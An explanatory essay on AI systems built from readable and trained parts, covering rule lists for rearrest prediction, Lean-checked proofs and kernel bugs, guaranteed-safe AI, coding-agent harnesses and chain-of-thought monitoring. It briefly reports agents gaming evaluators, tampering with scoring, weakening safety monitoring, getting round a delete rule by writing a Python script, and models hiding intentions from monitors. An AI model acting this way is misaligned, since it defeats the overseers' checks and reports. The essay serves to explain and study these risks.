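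AlphaEvolve's best programs predicted people's moves about as well as a neural network did, and predicted Gemini's moves better than the network did. Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses and don't claim that people or models work this way internally. Readable code suits this purpose because other researchers can see what it implies and test it.

Cynthia Rudin, whose rule lists Flint discusses, goes further and looks for the best possible simple model. Her team's program, CORELS, minimises

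share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules,

where people choose λ. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the predictions to be worth including. CORELS skips whole families of lists once it can prove that none of them will beat the best one so far, much as alpha-beta search skips replies in chess. When it finishes, it has proved that no list built from the available conditions does better on the training data.

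The best-known example predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years:

```
if      age 18 to 20 and male                 predict arrest
else if age 21 to 23 and 2 or 3 prior crimes  predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior crimes              predict arrest
else                                          predict no arrest
```

Anyone can apply this list by hand and see exactly what it predicts. Its predictions are right about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose full formula is secret. Rudin argues that courts therefore have no good reason to use a secret formula. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, responded to a similar comparison by saying that critics had exaggerated the product's complexity, since the risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 they had counted.

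A more general objection is that rearrest may be an unusually easy case for simple models. The available data predict arrests so weakly that a complicated model can hardly do better than a simple one. Simple rules over raw pixels would do much worse than a complicated model at recognising a cyclist in a camera image. The list is also limited by its data, which record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same behaviour, the list will repeat that pattern, although critics can at least see which rules are responsible.

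## Computer-checked mathematics: a small written checker for a trained prover

FunSearch's evaluators score a program on inputs that people chose, so they can miss a fault that appears only on other inputs. A mathematical proof covers every input. With a proof assistant, people or AI models write proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Mathematicians can then rely on a trained model's proof even if nobody has followed it, provided they also trust a few other things. All the cases below use the proof assistant Lean.

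### One theorem, step by step

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, introduces it with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. Here is one way to write it:

```
def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, hk⟩
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by subst hk; ring⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as one more than twice some whole number k. The second states the theorem, and everything after `by` is the proof. It takes the k that belongs to n and offers 2k² + 2k as the matching number for n². If n is 7, then k is 3 and the proof offers 24, which is right because 49 = 2 × 24 + 1. A helper program called `ring` then shows that this works for every k:

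(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

Lean expands these instructions into a longer expression that contains every step, and the kernel checks that expression against the statement. If a model gave 2k² + k instead, the sum for n = 7 would come to 43, and `ring` would fail, so there would be no proof. If `ring` had a bug and produced a wrong expression, the kernel should still reject it.

| Part | What can happen if it is wrong |
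|---|---|
| Trained model that writes the proof | The kernel rejects the proof |
| `ring` and other helpers | The kernel rejects the proof |
| Kernel | It accepts a false theorem |
| Compiler and computer that run the kernel | The kernel accepts a false theorem |
| Axioms, which Lean assumes without proof | If they contradict each other, anything is provable |
| Statement and its definitions | The kernel accepts a true theorem that nobody meant |

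### How a prover finds a proof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early success for this arrangement. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which is silver-medal standard. According to Lean FRO, which develops Lean, the *Nature* paper on that result was published in November 2025.

AlphaProof treats proving as a one-player game in which each move is a line of Lean. A trained network suggests moves and estimates how much of the proof is left, and a tree search explores the suggestions, much as in Leela Chess Zero. Lean determines with near certainty when a proof is finished, so the network can learn from its successes without a person marking them. It practised on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Mistranslations did little harm, because the network could still learn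 from a correct proof of the wrong statement. People translated the contest problems by hand, because those statements had to be right.

In August 2026 Anthropic used a different kind of search on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic set dozens of agents running its model Claude to turn a simplified version of that proof into Lean. In early attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform built around what DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind it, calls a tree of mathematical statements. The work went roughly like this:

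1. An agent splits a theorem into smaller statements that together imply it, and posts them.
2. Other agents check whether each statement is true as written.
3. An agent writes a Lean proof of one statement, taking the smaller ones beneath it as given.
4. Lean checks that proof. The platform marks the statement as proved once everything beneath it is proved too.

The second step saves effort because agents could otherwise spend days trying to prove something false. On the last morning, one agent found a counterexample to a statement that another had approved. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the agent that approved it had reasoned about one case instead of computing it. Mistakes like this can't get a false theorem past the kernel, but they can slow the project.

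The platform checks each proof separately, so it could mark statements "proved" in error, for instance if two relied on each other. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform as a single project, which would fail if the result used any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A tool called comparator then confirmed that the theorem matched a reference statement, and nanoda, a second kernel written independently in another programming language, accepted the whole proof.

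### The record in 2026

| Project | Work | Lean code | What people must read to know what Lean checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 11 days | 13 million lines | A one-line statement |
| Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom Math) | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | A statement resting on about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| OpenAI's October release | 722 manuscripts | Code with about 45% of them | A separate statement for each |

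The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry, and the classification is a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that translating the proof for computer checking exposed mistakes in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a flaw in a published argument and uses a different argument to avoid it.

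OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Lean's kernel always catches this kind of error, but a human referee may miss it.

Checking a proof requires no mathematical insight but can require a very powerful computer. Buzzard, who leads a separate project to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof. He refused to vouch for it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

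### A true statement that nobody meant

In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 3 − 5 is 0. That is convenient for programming, but it can change what a statement means. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone tries to express this for even numbers from 6 upwards by requiring the difference between the sum and n to be zero:

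```
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (he : Even n) (h : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The proof uses 3 for both primes, for every n. For n = 20 the difference is 6 − 20, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the condition holds although 3 + 3 is not 20. Writing `p + q = n` instead would fix the statement, and Lean would then reject this proof.

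In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading statement of this kind, and all six kernel checks he ran accepted it. When he tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary integer arithmetic, the pair 3 and 3 was right only for 6. The kernels made no mistake, because the statement they checked is true.

Some errors in a statement are less dangerous than this. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel would reject any attempted proof. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is therefore more likely to go unnoticed than one that makes it false.

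This also limits what people can infer from Axiom's success. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked Axiom's definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and he considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof that the list is complete should have failed if a definition had left out a real group, but a definition that accidentally let in too much would have made the theorem easier to prove.

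Sometimes the Lean statement is correct but weaker than the paper's result. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar gap in December. Lean accepted a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, while the six accompanying papers state that there are infinitely many.

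The written argument can differ from the checked one even when the theorems match. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. The Lean proof still establishes its formal statement, but it doesn't check the reasoning in OpenAI's paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though this is a worst-case result. Buzzard finds that a human expert can usually tell quite easily whether a Lean statement matches the intended one, unless it rests on thousands of lines of new definitions.

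### Extra axioms and faulty kernels

A proof can also rest on an assumption that its readers haven't noticed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how a few lines of Lean, posted by a security company in September 2026, appeared to prove the theorem. They used an option that lets compiled code settle a step, which means people have to trust the compiler too. When the request was to cut a short piece from an impossibly distant position in a text, Lean's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The proof concluded that the two were equal, and anything can be proved from that contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. A one-line command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals the extra assumption, because it shows a fourth axiom in addition to the standard three.

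Faults in the kernel are more serious. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), people had found very few in earlier years, but the number rose briefly in 2026 as AI models became good at finding bugs. Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) notes that it didn't affect people who checked proofs with comparator.

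A second fault, a few days later, did affect them. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that the Collatz rule always leads to 1. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that a definition in Lean can have an unused parameter. When the kernel built a simplified version of certain definitions, it dropped these parameters before checking them, so an invalid expression in one could go undetected. The developers proposed a fix an hour after receiving a report.

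The false proof had also passed an older version of nanoda, because of a different bug. That version did examine the hidden expression but failed to check a name inside it. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug a week earlier. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared using a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This weakens Paulson's objection but doesn't quite answer it, because the mistakes were found through a deliberate search, not because nanoda had rejected someone's proof.

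Lean's developers have since applied the method to the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel if the set theory it relies on is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so trust in con-leche partly depends on the older program. Bugs could also remain in the compiler, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the two versions match. A false proof would then have to exploit a similar bug in two unrelated compilers. In November 2026 mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

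Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. But AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its evaluators, and training a prover on whether the kernel accepts its proofs also rewards exploiting bugs in the kernel.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Anyone can open the files of Anthropic's proof, but when Anthropic asked Claude itself to assess them, Claude described them as "not readable as mathematics". They contain no comments, and the helper statements have machine-made names. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word.

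The proof is also hard to maintain. Moving it to a newer version of Lean and its standard library changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repair. But people can replace a single proof more safely than they can edit a trained network. Each proof relies only on the statements of the others, so any new proof of the same statement that the kernel accepts leaves the rest valid.

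Buzzard said the result "tells us nothing about mathematics", according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians already had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that they understood. His own project is slower because its members write general results that others can read and reuse. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

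### From theorems to actions

Some researchers want to control AI that acts in the world in the same way, with an untrusted system proposing actions and a trusted one requiring proof that they are safe. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach needs a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

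Suppose a trained network controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. In the world model, the pump adds u litres each minute, from 0 to 5, and a drain removes at least 1 litre. The specification is that the level x never exceeds 100 at the end of a minute. A checker then approves a setting only if

x + u − 1 ≤ 100.

At 97 litres it allows at most 4. It always allows the pump to be turned off, so there is always a safe choice. If the level starts at or below 100, each approved step keeps it there, so the tank never overflows whatever the network outputs, and nobody needs to understand the network to be sure of this.

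If the drain is blocked, the level goes from 97 to 101 and the tank overflows, even though the proof contains no error. Andrew Dickson's critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), centres on this problem. Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can only be as good as the model and measurements behind it. He also thinks the most worrying dangers from AI involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complicated to model in enough detail.

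Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee holds only relative to its world model. They reply that the model can be conservative, covering a range of possibilities instead of one prediction, and doesn't have to describe everything. If the tank's designers allow for the drain removing nothing, the checker allows 3 litres at a level of 97, and a blocked drain no longer undermines the guarantee. Dalrymple's research plan adds a monitor that watches for events the model didn't allow for and hands control to a simple backup system if one occurs.

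These replies work well for a tank, although someone could still empty a bucket into it. A model that allowed for every such event would rule out nearly every action. A monitor helps only if it notices the problem in time for the backup to act. This can be hard in driving, where a checker that receives no report of a closed lane will approve a plan to drive into it.

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. To confirm that Lean checked Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician can compare one line of code with a sentence that people have agreed on for centuries. Nobody has a comparable sentence for "do no serious harm". The paper sensibly suggests starting with narrower tasks and specific harms, but the early guarantees would then cover systems much more limited than a general assistant.

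A third objection in 2024 was that proofs about realistic systems would take far too much work. The authors expected AI to do much of that work, and the 2026 results support that expectation. Claude proved nearly 30,000 theorems in 11 days, and also proved a property of working software when it wrote con-leche. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed around the approach.

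The 2026 proofs contributed much less to the other two parts, because none of them needed a model of the physical world. The aircraft networks come closer to a full example, since Bak and Tran checked the early ones against a simplified model of flight and found them unsafe. That finding is useful even though the model favored the networks, but a proof of safety in the same model would have been much less useful to passengers.

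## Coding agents: the software around the model

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and changes code on someone's computer, often for hours. The trained model inside it only produces text. The harness, ordinary software that people can read and edit, turns that text into actions. *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, belongs to the harness. That figure leaves out the model's weights, so it doesn't measure how much the model decides.

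### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that prints dates in the wrong order.

1. **Context.** The harness assembles the model's input from standing instructions, notes about the project, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. At this point the model has no other information about the project.
2. **Tools.** The model answers with a request to use a tool, such as a search for "format_date". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the input, shortened if it is very long.
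3. **Permissions.** The model finds the faulty line, writes a replacement and asks to run the project's tests. The harness checks each request before acting on it. In codex-py, a Python version of OpenAI's Codex agent that Sengupta and Wang work on at JP Morgan, there are three layers of approval: a written policy, a risk assessment by a language model and a question to the user.
4. **Commands.** The harness runs the approved command in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and network connections the command can reach.
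5. **Long histories.** When the input gets close to the model's limit, the harness drops old material or has a model summarise it.
6. **Stopping.** The model reports that it has finished. A simple harness accepts this, while a stricter one runs the tests itself and sends any failure back to the model. The harness also ends a run that has used up its allowance of turns.

The trained model decides where to look, what is wrong, how to fix it and when to report success. The written code controls what the model sees, which of its requests go through and whether its report of success is accepted. These roles overlap, because trained models also produce the risk assessment in step 3 and some of the summaries in step 5.

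Harness code can be hard to predict even for the people who maintain it. Sengupta and Wang added published techniques to codex-py in several rounds and tested it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, which agents complete by typing commands. It solved 15 tasks without any of the techniques and 17 with an early set of them. Adding a step in which a model reviewed its own work lowered the score to 13, and three more techniques lowered it to 12. Differences this small could partly be luck, but Sengupta and Wang also found faults in the code. One new feature shortened long outputs before an older feature stored them for reuse, so the agent later worked from incomplete text. Another feature had never been connected to the program that runs the agent.

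### Christiano's argument and the reply

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that language-model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In the agents he had in mind, each call to the model does a task people understand, and the calls exchange information in a form people understand. He contrasted them with systems that developers train end to end.

Christiano gave several reasons. An agent can work by taking steps that a person would approve of, so its developers don't have to train it on a measurable outcome. Training on outcomes encourages reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by cheating, as AlphaEvolve did. An agent that gets more of its ability from its structure can also use weaker models, which he thought were less likely to learn to deceive their overseers. Splitting a task into parts also gives people more places to see what is going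 on and step in.

One commenter replied that this described very few real agents. They said that Auto-GPT, a popular agent at the time, did not really work, and that they knew of hardly any task where splitting up the work beat a good prompt. They expected companies to train models on long tasks in complicated environments and reward them for results. The models would then do more of their planning internally, and the code they wrote along the way would become less readable.

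Another reader gave Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, as a counterexample. Its developers had shown that several of its written parts improved its play. The first commenter suspected that such structures existed mainly because outsiders couldn't retrain the model, and that a company like OpenAI would probably train first and then add a little structure.

Christiano offered to bet on his view. He expected the gaps to widen between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning and its results with tools, and he expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference. But he didn't expect the structure to stay outside the model forever. He wrote that the obvious approach was to use the structure to get better results, then train the model to reproduce them. He wanted an overseer to score each action on its merits, without waiting for its consequences. The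 two sides therefore disagreed more about what kind of training would absorb the structure than about whether training would absorb it.

### What developers removed and what they added

The commenter was right about how companies would train agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a description of xAI's model Grok 4 Fast as "trained end-to-end with tool-use reinforcement learning". Osmani writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that models also become tied to the harness that developers used in the later stages of training.

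Developers have also removed harness parts as models improved. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish tasks too early as its input filled up. Summarising the history in place was not enough, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness start a fresh agent with a handover note. According to daniel-guooo's *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, they could drop these resets with Opus 4.5, and they stopped dividing long projects into sprints with Opus 4.6.

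Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes an employee saying that examples hold the new model back because it is "more imaginative than the examples we give it". The evaluations are good evidence that the models no longer need the removed instructions to write working code, but they might not detect a loss of caution or politeness.

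But Anthropic has also added structure to the software around its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) describes separate agents for planning, building and evaluating. One reason to separate them is that a model tends to overrate its own work.

The choice of harness still makes a large difference with the same model. On Terminal-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 58.0% of tasks in Claude Code and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, a harness people designed with this benchmark in mind. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that extra structure mainly makes up for weak models on short tasks but helps strong models on long ones. Christiano was therefore right that tools and structure would keep mattering.

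The remaining structure is only partly the kind Christiano hoped for. People can still read each command and edit that a model requests, but the model may do a lot of planning before requesting it. The sprints that Anthropic removed were closer to the understandable subtasks he described. Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. That now looks too optimistic, since Shah and Kathrotia list tampering with evaluators among the recurring failures of self-improving harnesses.

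Some parts of the harness won't go out of date in the same way. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* notes that developers also use the harness to enforce limits on cost and security. The owner may still want a spending limit even if a better model doesn't need reminding to run the tests.

### Finding a harness by search

Engineers have usually improved harnesses by reading logs of failed attempts and adjusting the code. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, automated this work. Their objective is

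H* = argmax over H of E[r(τ, x)],

where H is a harness, x is a task and τ is the record of what happens when a fixed model M attempts x inside H. The function r scores that record, E means the average over tasks and attempts, and H* is the harness with the highest average. The formula doesn't reward readable code.

The search works like this:

1. Researchers supply some existing harnesses, a set of practice tasks and a program that scores attempts. Software runs each harness and saves its code, scores and complete logs in a folder.
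2. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, reads whatever it chooses from the folder. In the most demanding experiment it read a median of 82 files per round.
3. The agent writes a few new harnesses, each as a single Python file.
4. A quick test discards any that don't run. Separate software scores the others and adds their results to the folder.
5. The loop repeats, typically for 20 rounds and about 60 harnesses.
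6. Where the amount of text the model has to read also matters, the researchers keep every harness that no other beats on both accuracy and text. They then run the final evaluation, whose results the agent never sees.

This makes the harness a search-found component, although a trained model proposes the candidates, as in FunSearch. FunSearch's model was given only two earlier functions at a time, whereas this agent can read the full history. In one experiment, the best harness reached 56.7% on the practice tasks when the agent had the full logs, but only 41.3% when it had just code and scores.

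| Tasks | Comparison | Found harness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text, three datasets | 40.9% (best hand-designed harness) | 48.6% |
| Classifying text, nine new datasets | 70.2% (same harness) | 73.1% |
| 200 hard mathematics problems, average of five models | 37.5% (keyword search for similar solved problems) | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 with Opus 4.6 | 74.7% (Terminus-KIRA) | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 | 35.5% (best listed rival) | 37.6% |

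The first gain is large but varies by dataset. Accuracy at predicting criminal charges rose from 29% to 45%, while accuracy on a chemistry dataset fell from 16% to 14%. In mathematics, the found harness scored 4.7 points higher than giving the model no solved problems, but plain keyword search also scored 3.4 points higher. Lee and colleagues call all five mathematics models "held-out", though they used one of them to choose the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2, they searched for the harness and scored it on the same 89 tasks, so a gain of one or two tasks with Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that the harness is better in general. Another harness, ForgeCode, is listed at 81.8%, but they couldn't reproduce that figure from its public code.

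A search takes a few hours, and testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs (a token is a short piece of text). But the harness it finds can cost less to run. In the first experiment, it added 11,400 tokens of context, compared with 50,800 for the best hand-designed harness.

The log of the Terminal-Bench search shows how hard it is to predict what a small edit will do. The agent's first two harnesses combined bug fixes with new instructions about cleaning up, and both did worse than the original. After comparing them, the agent concluded that the clean-up instructions had led the model to delete files the tasks needed. Four more attempts also did worse. The seventh only added a list of the computer's files, programming languages and available memory to the model's first input. This took about 80 lines of code, and the model no longer had to spend its first few turns looking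 for this information. Anyone can read those lines and see why they help, but the agent had also given plausible-sounding reasons for the six edits that failed.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in a similar project, *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Their editing agent had to predict which tasks each round of edits would fix and which it might break. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix were fixed, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. But although it could read every line of the harness, it foresaw only 11% of the tasks that broke, compared with 5% for random guesses.

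### A model that edits its own harness

In Meta-Harness, a strong agent usually improves the harness of a weaker model. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had each model improve its own harness. The software groups a model's failures by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. After 50 tool messages, one edit to MiniMax M2.5's harness prompts the model to stop repeating itself, choose the smallest remaining step and test it.

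The researchers split the tasks into two sets and showed the model its failures from only one of them. If a and b are the changes in the number of passes on the visible and hidden sets, the software accepts an edit only when

a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

An edit that gains five passes on the visible tasks but loses one on the hidden tasks fails this rule.

All three models improved on both sets of tasks in all three benchmarks. The largest gain was for GLM-5 on AppWorld, where agents work across several apps, from 44.4% to 85.0%. The smallest was for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, from 52.0% to 55.5%. Its gain on the hidden repairs was one extra success in 66 attempts. The hidden tasks helped decide which edits were kept, so they are not an independent test, and some of the improvement on them follows from that selection rule.

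| Project | Who edits the harness | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | The weights of the model in the harness, the tasks and the scoring |
| Self-Harness | The model that runs in the harness | The model's weights, its budget, the tasks and the scoring |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | An agent using the same model as the harness | The model and its settings, the scoring program and the starting prompt, which the agent can't delete |

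The gains seem to carry over to other models better than to other tasks. Lin and colleagues developed their harness on Terminal-Bench 2 with GPT-5.4 at one reasoning setting. The unchanged harness also raised scores on that benchmark by 2.3 to 10.1 points with three other models and two other settings of GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, a gain of two tasks out of 500.

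A better harness may also help a model finish without making it much more accurate. Seyoum and Mittur (2026), in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*, tested this at NVIDIA with 12 debugging tasks, each attempted five times. Attempts that reached an answer rose from 34 to all 60, but correct answers rose only from 17 to 21. For another model, a large gain on four tasks disappeared when they tested the harness on all 12.

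### Who writes the harness, and who reads it

"Hand-written" is becoming an inaccurate description of a harness. Willison reports that Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that works through the messaging service Slack, now lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product engineering changes. Claude therefore contributes much of the code in its own harness. People still review critical changes, but the team increasingly relies on automated review for the product's outer layers. Decrypt reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code as of October 2026, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

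Code works the same way whoever wrote it, but according to Flint, people come to understand a program while writing it. When a model writes the program, they have to understand it by reading it instead, and there is more and more to read. Anthropic's engineers found that merges per day, the number of finished changes added to the shared code each day, had grown more than tenfold.

Published harnesses are already very large. Willison counted 844,530 lines of code in xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, and 950,933 in OpenAI's Codex. xAI published Grok Build's code and disabled its upload feature after users discovered in July 2026 that the agent could upload the whole folder it ran in to the company's cloud storage. One user reported that it had uploaded their passwords, documents and photos.

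*Grok Build is Now Open Source* (xAI, 2026) invites people to read the source to see exactly how the harness works. Reading all of it at ten seconds a line would take one person about 14 months of full-time work. The project had 26,662 stars on GitHub by September, but a star doesn't show that someone has read the code. xAI doesn't accept outside contributions, and *Grok Build Goes Open Source* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that the public code is a copy of an internal version. The first release came as a single block, without the history that would show who or what wrote each part.

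Perhaps nobody has read all of it. Willison explored it with Claude Code's help and found what remained of the upload feature, including a function that now only returns an error. Most people will probably read such code this way, asking a trained model to find the relevant part and then checking that part themselves. This works well for a specific question, such as whether the program still uploads files, but less well for finding problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

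Grok Build has one advantage over X's published feed code. Users can compile Grok Build and run it with a model on their own computer, so they can know that the code they read is the code they use.

### When a permission rule limits the model

A sentence in the prompt such as "never delete files outside the project" is only a request, because the weights determine whether the model follows it. Seyoum and Mittur checked that their search rules appeared in the model's input. In one successful attempt, the model still left out a declaration that the rules required before any search.

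A rule in the harness's code is stronger, but a model may find a way around it. Here is a simple one:

```
if the command is "rm" (delete)
and the file is outside the project
then refuse
```

The model could write a short Python program that deletes the file and then ask to run the program. The command would then be "python", so the rule wouldn't apply. This can happen without any harmful intent, since trying another method after an error is normal and often useful for a coding agent.

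A sandbox closes this gap by restricting what commands can do instead of how they are worded. If the operating system blocks changes outside the project folder, the deletion fails whichever program attempts it. Like the checker for the water tank, a sandbox works whatever the model's weights are. But it covers only actions that go through it, so an agent with access to the user's email account could still delete messages there.

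The model must also be unable to change the rule. An agent with permission to edit a project can also edit a list of forbidden commands stored in a settings file inside that project. Lin and colleagues gave their editing agent read-only access to the scoring program, the logs and the model's settings so that it couldn't raise its score by switching off the scoring program or giving the model more time to reason. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

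An agent that writes code for its own harness can also propose changes to the code that limits its permissions. Whether a limit stays in place then depends on whoever approves those changes. If the reviewer is another model, a trained component makes that decision about a written limit.

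## GPT-6 Astra: reasoning in text and inside the network

People who supervise a coding agent can check its commands and can often read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. This text may mention a bad plan before the model carries it out, so AI companies use other models as monitors to read it and raise alarms. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did better than its predecessor on most of the company's behaviour tests. It can also do much more without writing its reasoning down, which leaves monitors with less to read.

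### From programmed steps to trained ones

Early chatbots went straight to an answer. In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on sums and puzzles if the prompt asked for intermediate steps or gave examples of them.

Tree-of-thoughts prompting, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023, put more of the method into hand-written code. One test was a game in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. An ordinary program asked the model for possible first moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The program then had the model judge whether each set of remaining numbers could still reach 24, kept the five most promising sets, and repeated the process. From 4, 4 and 10, the move 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single line of reasoning.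 As in Stockfish, people wrote the search and a trained network supplied the judgements.

Developers then trained the method into the weights. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In outline, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a check scores the results, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that scored well more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its models learn in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. People can still read the steps, but they no longer choose them or program when the model gives up on an idea.

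Scoring a model's chain of thought during training is risky. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalising particular content there can teach the model to hide a bad intention instead of dropping it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra.

### How much a word can carry

A language model writes one token at a time. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 16.6. Inside the network, the same position might have a vector of 8,000 16-bit numbers, which can hold 128,000 bits, over 7,000 times as much. These are upper limits, and a model may use only a small part of either.

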